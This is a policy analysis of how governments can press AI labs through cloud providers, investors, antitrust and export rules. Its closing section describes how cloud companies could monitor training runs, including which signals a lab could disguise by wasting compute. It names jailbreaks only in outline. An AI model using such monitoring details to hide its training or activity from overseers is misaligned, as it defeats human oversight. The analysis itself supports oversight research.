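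Researchers who find a security flaw normally tell the maker first and give it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, before publishing. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and it did not publish the technique. But Amazon went to the government within two days of Fable's release, which left Anthropic little time to respond. Whether that was too soon depends on how dangerous the flaw was, and Amazon's critics and the government disagree about that.

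Amazon also had commercial interests on several sides, because it invests in Anthropic and OpenAI, supplies both, and develops models that compete with theirs.

Amazon stood to lose from the shutdown as an investor in Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares, and as a reseller, because its cloud lost access to the two models. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic and has invested in OpenAI, so it could gain if customers moved to other models. It also gained a chance to show that it was a reliable partner to an administration that decides on its contracts and permits.

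There is no public evidence that Jassy meant to harm Anthropic. His reported remark that all frontier models worried him is evidence against that motive, since a broader crackdown would also have hurt Amazon's other interests. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether he expected export controls, though he almost certainly knew how strained relations were between Anthropic and the administration. After the order, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations.

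Even so, the conflict of interest is a problem if officials have to act within hours, because they can't easily tell whether a company is reporting the most dangerous flaw it knows of or the one in a competitor's product. A shared scale for judging jailbreaks would help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first measure and higher on the last.

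### Did the government have leverage through Amazon?

Anthropic released Fable to the public and refused to withdraw it, then withdrew it under threat of prosecution. It later tightened the safeguards and promised officials a larger role in future releases.

Amazon supplied information, while the Commerce Department threatened penalties. Amazon did not threaten to stop renting servers to Anthropic, and there is no report that anyone asked it to. The episode counts as leverage through a partner only if officials asked for Amazon's opinion, as Politico's source says, and not if Jassy volunteered it.

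It is less certain that the government would have issued the order without Amazon. The NSA reportedly wanted controls already, and several other companies were calling officials. But the government had not objected to Fable's release, and it acted a day after Jassy's call. Amazon's report probably determined when the government acted and gave officials who already wanted controls a specific reason for them.

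OpenAI's experience suggests that the government can change a lab's release without involving a cloud company. In late June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. By then, officials had shown what they could do to a lab that refused. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

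Researchers with no commercial tie to Anthropic, such as a university team or government testers, could have found the same weakness. Fable was open to the public, and Amazon's researchers only needed to send it prompts. They did not use billing records, model weights or anything else a cloud company sees because it hosts a lab.

Others would have found it harder to get the government to act on the same report so quickly. Few academics can speak to the Treasury secretary on the day they ask. Amazon's stake in Anthropic may also have made its warning more convincing, because the company seemed to be speaking against its own financial interest. Officials might have dismissed the report if it had come from a competitor with no investment in Anthropic. CAISI is the most likely exception, since it has no commercial interest in any lab and belongs to the department that issued the order.

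## Do antitrust inquiries weaken these ties or give governments another means of pressure?

Competition authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs since 2023, but none has broken one up. Microsoft reduced its influence over OpenAI during a British investigation, though OpenAI's need for more compute may be a better explanation for the change. There is no public evidence that any antitrust inquiry has changed a lab's safety decision. But cloud companies want open inquiries closed, so officials might be able to use those inquiries to put pressure on them.

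| Inquiry | Main question | Result | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study of Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic | How do the partnerships work? | Staff report, January 2025 | No known enforcement case |
| UK review of Amazon–Anthropic | Did the companies do enough UK business for a review? | No | Closed September 2024 |
| UK review of Google–Anthropic | Did Google have material influence? | No | Closed November 2024 |
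| UK review of Microsoft–OpenAI | Had Microsoft moved from influence to control? | No | Closed March 2025 |
| EU review of Microsoft–OpenAI | Had Microsoft gained lasting control? | No | No known formal case since June 2024 |
| US search monopoly case against Google | Should Google have to sell its AI stakes? | Justice Department dropped the demand, March 2025 | Google kept its stake in Anthropic |

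### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies in these partnerships to hand over their contracts and related internal documents. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The published report leaves out many names and details, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership has a certain term, but not which one. Staff did not try to judge whether the partnerships were legal or harmed competition.

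The FTC staff finding closest to a safety decision concerns release dates. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Under this term, a lab that wanted to keep a risky model on its own service for the first month, where it could watch more closely for misuse, would have to launch on the partner's cloud too, or wait. The term doesn't let the partner choose the date, but a partner that was slow to prepare might delay the launch.

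At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice gives the company time to object or to tell a government official.

The labs also promised to spend much of their partners' investment on those partners' cloud services, an arrangement FTC staff call "circular spending". Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly required Anthropic to spend $4 billion over five years. One cloud company wrote internally that it risked little by building data centres for its lab, because it could rent them to others or use them itself if the lab ran out of money. A company that expects to reuse its data centres can more believably threaten to cut off a lab's access to them.

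Moving to another cloud can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

Some cloud companies could see much more than billing records. One received weekly revenue figures from its lab, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other's teams, which one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for sharing technology. An engineer in that position might hear about a failed safety test. In its summary of the study, the FTC left open how the cloud companies share such information between their AI, investment and cloud teams.

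Two Republican commissioners objected to the part of the report about the partnerships' possible effects, which includes the warnings about switching costs and sensitive information. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported publication but told readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism", arguing that the study was too short and narrow to support broad conclusions. Ferguson's objection doesn't affect the report's description of the contracts. President Trump made him chair of the FTC three days after the statement. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

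### How the UK measures influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives an investor any of three levels of control over a company, or moves it from a lower level to a higher one, if the companies do enough business in the UK. At the lowest level, "material influence", the investor can only influence the company's policy, meaning how it behaves in the market, including its strategy. An investor with "de facto control" can determine that policy without a controlling interest. The highest level is a controlling interest.

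The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after Microsoft helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. But it was too late to review the 2019 investment, which CMA staff had not thought worth investigating at the time because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK. The CMA could now act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control of OpenAI.

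The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, although it had "a high level of material influence". The CMA concluded that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its supply of compute. It also found that OpenAI had approached Microsoft in early 2023 about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the published decision leaves out Microsoft's response. But OpenAI had also found new investors and made deals that didn't suit Microsoft. The CMA judged that Microsoft had influenced Sam Altman's return to OpenAI but had not driven it.

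OpenAI changed its account of Microsoft's influence during the inquiry. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these possible means of influence. The later account may be more accurate, but OpenAI had a new reason to stress Microsoft's power, because it was planning a restructuring that it expected Microsoft to use to gain more influence. In 2025 OpenAI executives considered a formal complaint against Microsoft.

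### Did the British inquiry loosen Microsoft's hold?

Microsoft gave up its seat as an observer on OpenAI's board and its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute while authorities were examining their partnership. The compute terms changed in January 2025, and the CMA closed its case six weeks later, partly because of that change. The law firm Macfarlanes also notes that important terms changed during the 15-month investigation.

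Both companies had a reason to loosen the contract before the CMA decided. But the CMA linked the new terms to OpenAI's growing demand for compute, and OpenAI announced Stargate, a data centre venture with other investors, on the same day as those terms. The inquiry may have made Microsoft more willing to agree to the change, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

Giving up the observer seat may also have changed little in practice. FTC staff cite a company spokesperson who said Microsoft would keep receiving information from OpenAI, partly through regular meetings that would also cover safety and security.

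### How a partnership can escape merger review

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It closed the case because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined market shares were too small. It did consider whether Google had material influence and found none. Google held no votes, and Anthropic was free to buy compute and sell its models elsewhere. Both investors have since put much more money into Anthropic.

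The European Commission's test is stricter in one respect, because EU merger law applies only when one company gains lasting control of another. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained that control over OpenAI. She planned to ask more questions about exclusivity under the EU's separate rules on agreements that restrict competition.

The CMA's head of mergers, Joel Bamford, warned that its Microsoft decision was about jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. Merger law applies at the point when one company gains influence or control over another, but a lab can become dependent on a cloud company gradually. It might rent 20 per cent of its compute from the company in its first year and 70 per cent by its fourth,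 just by placing larger orders. The cloud company could then stop most of the lab's work even if it owned no shares in the lab.

The tests also concern commercial policy as a whole. A partner that could delay one dangerous model, but could not decide the lab's prices, products or strategy, would probably not have de facto control, even though it could affect a safety decision.

### The proposed sale of Google's AI stakes

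In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. That November the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stakes in companies with AI products and make no new investments in them. Prosecutors argued that such companies might one day compete with Google's search engine, and that owning part of them would help Google protect its monopoly, as Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025) explains.

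Anthropic opposed the plan, telling the court in February 2025 that the proposal had "blindsided" it, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). It argued that a forced sale would lower its market value, make it harder to develop new products, and help its larger competitors. Godoy of Reuters reported that Anthropic named OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely beneficiaries.

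The Justice Department dropped the demand on 7 March, less than two months after Trump took office. Its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says evidence gathered since November showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". Mintz sees the change as a sign of the new administration's lighter approach to AI. Both may be right, since Anthropic had given the department a plausible reason to reconsider and the new leadership was probably more willing to listen.

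Prosecutors still worried that Google could use its money "to exercise influence in AI companies", so they asked for advance notice of its new AI investments in order to review each one. Anthropic opposed this too. *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (Perlman, 2025) reported in April that Mehta had refused the company's request to take part in the remedies phase. In court papers the next month, Anthropic argued that the rule would be a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies, Godoy later reported.

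Anthropic had an obvious financial interest in this argument, but the notice rule, which was meant to limit Google's influence over a lab, could also have given officials a new way to press it. If a lab needed $5 billion from Google to pay for a data centre, three months of official questions could cause serious trouble even if the department eventually approved the investment.

The remedies Mehta ordered in September 2025 let Google keep its AI stakes and its Chrome browser, both of which prosecutors had wanted it to sell. Both sides appealed in early 2026. Google bought more shares in Anthropic that year despite the case.

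### Would weaker ties protect a lab?

If an inquiry ends an exclusive contract, the lab can spread its work across several suppliers, as OpenAI now does. A government trying to deny the lab computing power would then have to get several companies to act at once, which is harder than getting one to act, even if the government has some leverage over all of them.

Forcing a cloud company to sell its shares in a lab could make a threat to cut the lab off more believable, but it could also give the company less reason to urge the lab to give in to a government. If a regulator made Amazon sell its stake in Anthropic, for example, Amazon would have much less to lose by cutting Anthropic off, but it would also have no shares to protect by persuading Anthropic to comply.

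Having more suppliers also means that more companies may learn about a lab's plans, and any of them could pass that knowledge to officials.

### What an open inquiry gives officials

An investigation takes up a company's time and runs up legal fees even if it ends without charges, and officials largely decide how long it lasts. The CMA took 15 months to conclude that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. When the CMA closed that case, Microsoft still faced a separate British investigation of its cloud business (Bloomberg, *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog*, 2025).

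Newer inquiries cover the cloud companies more broadly. The FTC reportedly opened an antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that covers its cloud and AI businesses, and was questioning Microsoft's competitors in early 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the EU's special rules for dominant platforms.

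An official could let Microsoft know that the FTC would treat it more leniently if OpenAI dropped a restriction on military use. Microsoft would then have a reason to raise the restriction with OpenAI, and nobody would need to mention OpenAI in the inquiry's files. Such a bargain has been easier to imagine since March 2025, when Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, bringing the agency closer to the White House.

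Antitrust settlements can restrict politically sensitive business decisions. In 2025, the FTC allowed two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on condition that the merged company not join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. The FTC's stated concern was collusion between advertising agencies, a normal subject for antitrust law. A settlement with a cloud company might similarly include terms about which AI models it carries or which uses it forbids.

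This power has limits. An offer to drop an inquiry if a cloud company punished a lab for its speech would closely resemble the conduct alleged in *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court held would be unconstitutional if proven. The president also doesn't control every plaintiff. In the Google case, 38 state attorneys general joined the Justice Department, and they could have continued without it.

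This kind of pressure remains only a possibility, because no official is publicly known to have made such an offer about a lab. The changes to Microsoft's contract affected where OpenAI could buy compute, and the loss of the observer seat affected what Microsoft heard at board meetings. Neither is known to have changed which models OpenAI released or what safeguards it used.

### The FTC's 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

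The FTC also enforces consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In the summer of 2026 it began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under this law. The investigation became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). Two weeks later the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both labs (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

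The FTC's AI safety probe puts direct pressure on the labs and has nothing to do with their cloud contracts. Its demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives.

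Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demands appear to confirm this. The timing did hurt Anthropic, but OpenAI also received a subpoena, people at other AI companies received demands to testify, and the FTC said it would contact more organisations later. The FTC also has an ordinary reason to investigate, since customers who rely on a lab's claims about its safeguards may be harmed if those claims are false.

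This investigation seems the most likely of the inquiries described here to change a safety decision. Anthropic says it could lead to significant costs and changes in how its models are designed. If the FTC found that a lab had advertised a safeguard that didn't work, it could seek an order requiring a better one. The investigation might also make labs less open, because a frank public account of a failed safeguard could become evidence against the company that wrote it. Neither lab is publicly known to have changed a model because of the investigation.

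The subpoenas also make the government less dependent on cloud companies for information about AI labs. The FTC can demand safety records directly from a lab, without waiting for a cloud company to volunteer what it knows.

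## Do other governments have the same leverage?

China could probably make its cloud companies cut off a lab, but it can also give the lab orders directly. The Gulf states own shares in American labs, but they need American permission to buy the chips for their data centres. The EU and Britain can regulate models but have few large suppliers to pressure. The clearest example of a government denying labs compute through their suppliers is a November 2026 American rule that discourages data centres around the world from renting to Chinese companies.

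### Who owns and supplies the Chinese labs

Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax are three of China's leading independent labs. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, and Tencent, which also sells cloud services, have invested in all three.

| Lab | Alibaba | Tencent | Government-linked investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | About 36% in February 2024, probably less now | Stake not public | China Mobile (reported) |
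| Zhipu | Stake not given | Stake not given | Funds in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai |
| MiniMax | 11.36% (August 2026) | 2.37% (January 2026) | Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund |

The Moonshot figure, from Clay's *How Much Did Moonshot AI Raise?*, is the least certain. Moonshot has sold shares several times since, most recently at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to Sacra, a research firm. Bloomberg Law's *China AI Startup Moonshot Targets $10 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Alibaba and Tencent put in more money in early 2026. But the food delivery company Meituan led the next round, and Zhang's *Moonshot AI (月之暗面) Completes $2 Billion Funding Round* lists the state-owned phone company China Mobile among the investors.

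Zhipu has the closest ties to government. DIGITIMES lists funds from Beijing and Hangzhou among Zhipu's backers, and Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) also lists investors backed by Shanghai.

MiniMax's ties are the best documented because it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) shows that an Alibaba executive is one of its nine directors. But the founders control the company through shares with ten votes each. At the listing, Alibaba owned 12.52 per cent of the shares but had 3.69 per cent of the votes, according to taibo.cn.

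MiniMax paid Alibaba's cloud business $10 million in 2024, $75.9 million in 2025 and almost as much in the first half of 2026 alone. In August the two companies agreed to raise the annual limit on these purchases to $300 million for 2026 and $500 million for 2028, if MiniMax's other shareholders approved. The limits exist because Alibaba is a large shareholder in MiniMax, and Hong Kong's listing rules restrict a company's dealings with such shareholders. Anthropic has to pay its suppliers a minimum, but MiniMax can buy less from Alibaba if it finds a better offer. Every six months, MiniMax compares Alibaba's prices with those of at least two other suppliers.

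MiniMax could therefore probably move its work to another Chinese cloud. That would protect it from Alibaba but not from the Chinese government, which regulates all Chinese cloud companies.

### What Beijing controls

The Chinese government has shown that it can make its largest technology companies obey. It stopped the stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) the next year for abusing its market position. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. If officials told Alibaba to stop renting computing power to a lab, it would probably comply.

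There is no public case of Chinese officials pressuring an AI lab through its cloud provider, and they have simpler methods. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required security assessments for many AI services before they open to the public. Officials also influence who may invest in a lab. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the state planning agency had told Moonshot and other companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it.

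The Chinese government is now extending its control to the release of models abroad. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Once others have copied the weights, neither the lab nor the government can take them back, so a state that wants control has to act before the release.

In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

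In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. Days later, an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the same account said the proposed controls would apply to handing over a Chinese model or installing it on servers abroad, but not to foreigners using it through a website or app.

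If the Chinese government adopts these rules, it will decide who a lab may release a model to, which is a safety decision. It would regulate the lab directly, so it wouldn't need to act through Alibaba or Tencent. The public record doesn't show whether officials have already made a lab hold back a model or add a safeguard.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

American export controls limit sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, but Chinese labs have been able to rent them in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule to restrict these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipments.

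The rule affects labs through their suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and also when its customers are companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

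The rule's threshold is a total chip performance equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, which is a small fraction of what a frontier lab trains on. Data centres that are linked to work as one count together, so an owner can't avoid the rule by splitting a large customer's computing between them. Owners already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

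Suppose a company in Malaysia rents 5,000 chips to Moonshot and 20,000 to other customers. If it keeps serving Moonshot without a licence, it may be unable to buy new American chips for any of its customers. Dropping Moonshot would cost it a fifth of its business at first, but it could probably rent the chips to someone else. Asian data centre operators are already approaching American companies to replace their Chinese customers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

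The rule affected Moonshot within days of its announcement, when the company dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, The Information reported in *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Earlier in November, Moonshot had been looking for Nvidia chips at smaller European cloud companies, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. The new rule also covers those companies.

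People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that it now releases a major model about every six months. They expected the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. But Moonshot may still find a licensed supplier or use more Chinese chips. Z.ai's next large model is also behind schedule, but the rule doesn't explain the whole delay. One source partly blamed American labs' better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

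All three conditions for leverage seem to hold in Moonshot's case. The data centre owners can hurt Moonshot without losing much themselves, Moonshot has few other places to get the same chips, and the US government can threaten the owners' future supply. But the government wants Chinese companies to have less computing power. It is not asking Moonshot to withdraw a model or add a safeguard, so Moonshot can't get its chips back by changing a safety decision.

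US officials came closer to making a demand in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, and Scott Bessent said the government might impose sanctions on Chinese companies for such copying. Moonshot denied the accusation. By August it was negotiating with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for up to 30 per cent of what they earned from running K3, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). An agreement would increase Moonshot's revenue but also Washington's power over the company, because sanctions could stop the payments.

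### Gulf money and American chips

MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has put money into several American labs. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). If MGX asked a lab for a favour, the lab could reasonably assume that the government wanted it too.

MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024 and in xAI two months later, and it co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. It was also one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture. No known public document gives MGX a board seat, a veto or a say over any lab's usage policy. It may have some ordinary shareholder votes, but these would not let it choose a majority of the board at Anthropic or OpenAI.

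In 2024 Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state investor, agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. CNBC reported that those shares had no voting rights and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers because of national security concerns.

Investors can still gain influence without votes. In a 2025 message to staff that Wired obtained, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. He opposed building large training centres there, and he worried that the prospect of money in later rounds would give Gulf investors some "soft power" to press for such things. He thought Anthropic should find out how much it could raise without agreeing to them, and refuse if asked. The message is unusually direct evidence that the head of a lab took influence through persuasion seriously, but it was a warning about the future. Anthropic isn't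 known to have changed a safety decision for a Gulf investor, and it has needed their money less since its stock market listing.

The Gulf states could also gain influence by hosting data centres. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a data centre project in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, more than half the capacity OpenAI was renting at the end of that year. The first part was to have only 0.2 gigawatts. If the UAE shut down that part during a dispute, OpenAI would have to move some work elsewhere but would keep most of its compute.

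The UAE would also risk its supply of chips. Its main AI company, G42, removed equipment made by China's Huawei to satisfy Washington before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The 2026 rule restored formal licence requirements for a group of countries including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. As long as the two countries depend on these licences, Washington probably has more leverage over Gulf data centres than Gulf governments have over American labs.

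### Regulators with few suppliers

The EU has clearer legal powers over AI models than the US government does. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can test a general-purpose model, require its developer to hand over information, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

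A lab could avoid such an order by leaving Europe, but it would lose a large market. The Commission can therefore influence safeguards without going through a cloud company. Britain has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute tests models through voluntary agreements with labs.

Neither has much control over suppliers. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European companies had about 15 per cent of the European cloud market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Mistral, the leading French lab, is building its own data centres to rely less on the large cloud companies, but those data centres use Nvidia's chips.

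European officials worry more that Washington could use these suppliers against Europe. Two disputes in 2025 over Microsoft's services show how a government's order can affect a customer in another country.

### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and put the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on the sanctions list. American companies that provide services to someone on the list risk penalties. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

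Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It told The New York Times that it had since changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations, and that four judges whom the US sanctioned in June had kept their accounts.

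Both versions can be true. The court kept its service and Khan lost his, but it isn't clear whether Microsoft insisted on this or the court agreed to it to protect everyone else's accounts. Either way, the sanctions caused the change. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, according to Handelsblatt.

### The Indian refinery

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to stop. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the services.

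Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing with the EU how to keep Nayara's services running, but it gave little public explanation for the suspension. EU sanctions apply to business that a company does wholly or partly in the EU, and Microsoft has large operations there, so its lawyers may have cut off Nayara as a precaution. The lawsuit probably hastened the reversal, although Microsoft may already have been looking for a lawful way to restore access.

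Nayara's case shows that a government can affect a foreign customer through a company based in another country, as long as that company does enough business in the government's own territory. The EU could therefore put some pressure on an American hyperscaler, though it couldn't easily make one drop a large American lab.

In April 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure Europeans by promising to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. A lawsuit might delay an order, but Microsoft didn't promise to disobey one that the courts upheld.

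### How far the comparison with US labs goes

The suppliers in these cases responded to formal legal measures, even when their duties were unclear. Microsoft acted after sanctions, and Moonshot's Indonesian deal collapsed after the Commerce Department published a rule. But the hyperscalers kept working with Anthropic when Pete Hegseth announced a ban that had no legal basis. Suppliers seem much more likely to cut off a customer when they could face penalties for serving that customer.

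The suppliers also had far less to lose than Amazon would by cutting off Anthropic. Microsoft could do without a refinery's email subscriptions, and a data centre owner can replace Moonshot with another customer. But a lab that lost a training cluster might need months to replace it, whereas Khan could open a new email account in an afternoon.

An American lab also has better ways to resist. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts and won in one. Moonshot has little chance of overturning an American rule that formally applies to its suppliers. A Chinese lab that defied Beijing would have no court as independent as America's to protect it.

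None of the foreign cases involved a government using a supplier to change a lab's safeguards or usage policy. Washington objected to Khan's investigations, the EU objected to Nayara's Russian ties, and the chip rule was meant to limit Chinese computing power. These cases are better evidence that suppliers will obey sanctions and export controls than that a lab would give up a safety rule to get its service back.

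## Would oversight through cloud companies make AI safer?

Cloud companies could help a regulator notice when a lab trains a very large model without declaring it. They would be much worse at judging whether the model is dangerous, because they normally can't see its code, training data or test results, and some of them compete with the labs they would be judging. In 2024, Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for giving cloud companies a role, proposing that they assist AI regulators much as banks help governments detect money laundering.

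### Four jobs for a cloud company

A bank checks who its customers are, keeps records of their transfers and can block a suspicious payment. Heim and colleagues would give cloud companies four similar jobs:

- **Security:** protect labs' models and data from theft.
- **Record keeping:** keep data on how much compute each customer uses, so that investigators can trace a model after an accident.
- **Verification:** check that customers are who they claim to be, and that their work matches what they told the regulator.
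- **Enforcement:** limit or cut off compute for customers that break the rules.

These duties would supplement rules for the labs. A regulator that relies only on labs' own reports may not notice a missing one, but a cloud company knows when a lab rents 60,000 of its chips. Few companies can supply that many, so the regulator would not have many to deal with.

Cloud companies already do much of the first two jobs for business reasons. But according to the paper, their usual security would probably not stop expert hackers working for a government.

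### What a provider can see

The table summarises what a cloud company could learn without reading a customer's code or data, based on the paper's survey of current practice.

| Data | What it shows | Can a lab disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | The largest training run the customer could have done | Hardly at all, because the provider bills for them |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are training a model or running one for users | Yes, but probably by wasting compute |
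| Activity inside each machine | A closer count of the calculations done | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, training data and test results | What the model learned and how the lab tested it | No need, because providers normally can't see them |

A provider estimates the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached and the time they ran. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, each a single multiplication or addition. Heim and colleagues estimate that a lab would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 34 per cent of top speed for 90 days, to do that many.

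Training also leaves a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with each other in regular ways, but send little to the internet. In one experiment, software trained on such measurements told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy.

According to the paper, this result would probably not hold in a commercial data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even 95 per cent accuracy might be too low. Suppose a provider handled 1,000 large jobs in a year, of which ten were frontier training runs. Software that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would flag about 50 harmless jobs along with nine or ten of the frontier runs.

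Some newer chips have a sealed area that can run a program and produce a signed record of what it did. A lab might be able to use this record to show a regulator that its model had passed a particular safety test, without revealing the model's weights. When the paper appeared, developers had not yet shown that these methods work in full-scale use.

### From a rental to a regulator's decision

Suppose a law requires labs to submit a safety plan before any training run above 10^26 operations. A lab asks to rent 60,000 H100 chips from a cloud company for 90 days. The company checks who owns the lab and asks what the chips are for. The lab replies that it will train five models, each using about a fifth of that many operations.

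Two weeks later, the cloud company sees all 60,000 chips exchanging data as a single system. Chips training five separate models would normally form five groups with little traffic between them. The cloud company asks the lab to explain, gets an unconvincing answer and reports the mismatch. The lab has now done about a sixth of the training. The regulator could let the training continue provided outside testers examine the model before release, or order the cloud company to pause the chips until the safety plan arrives.

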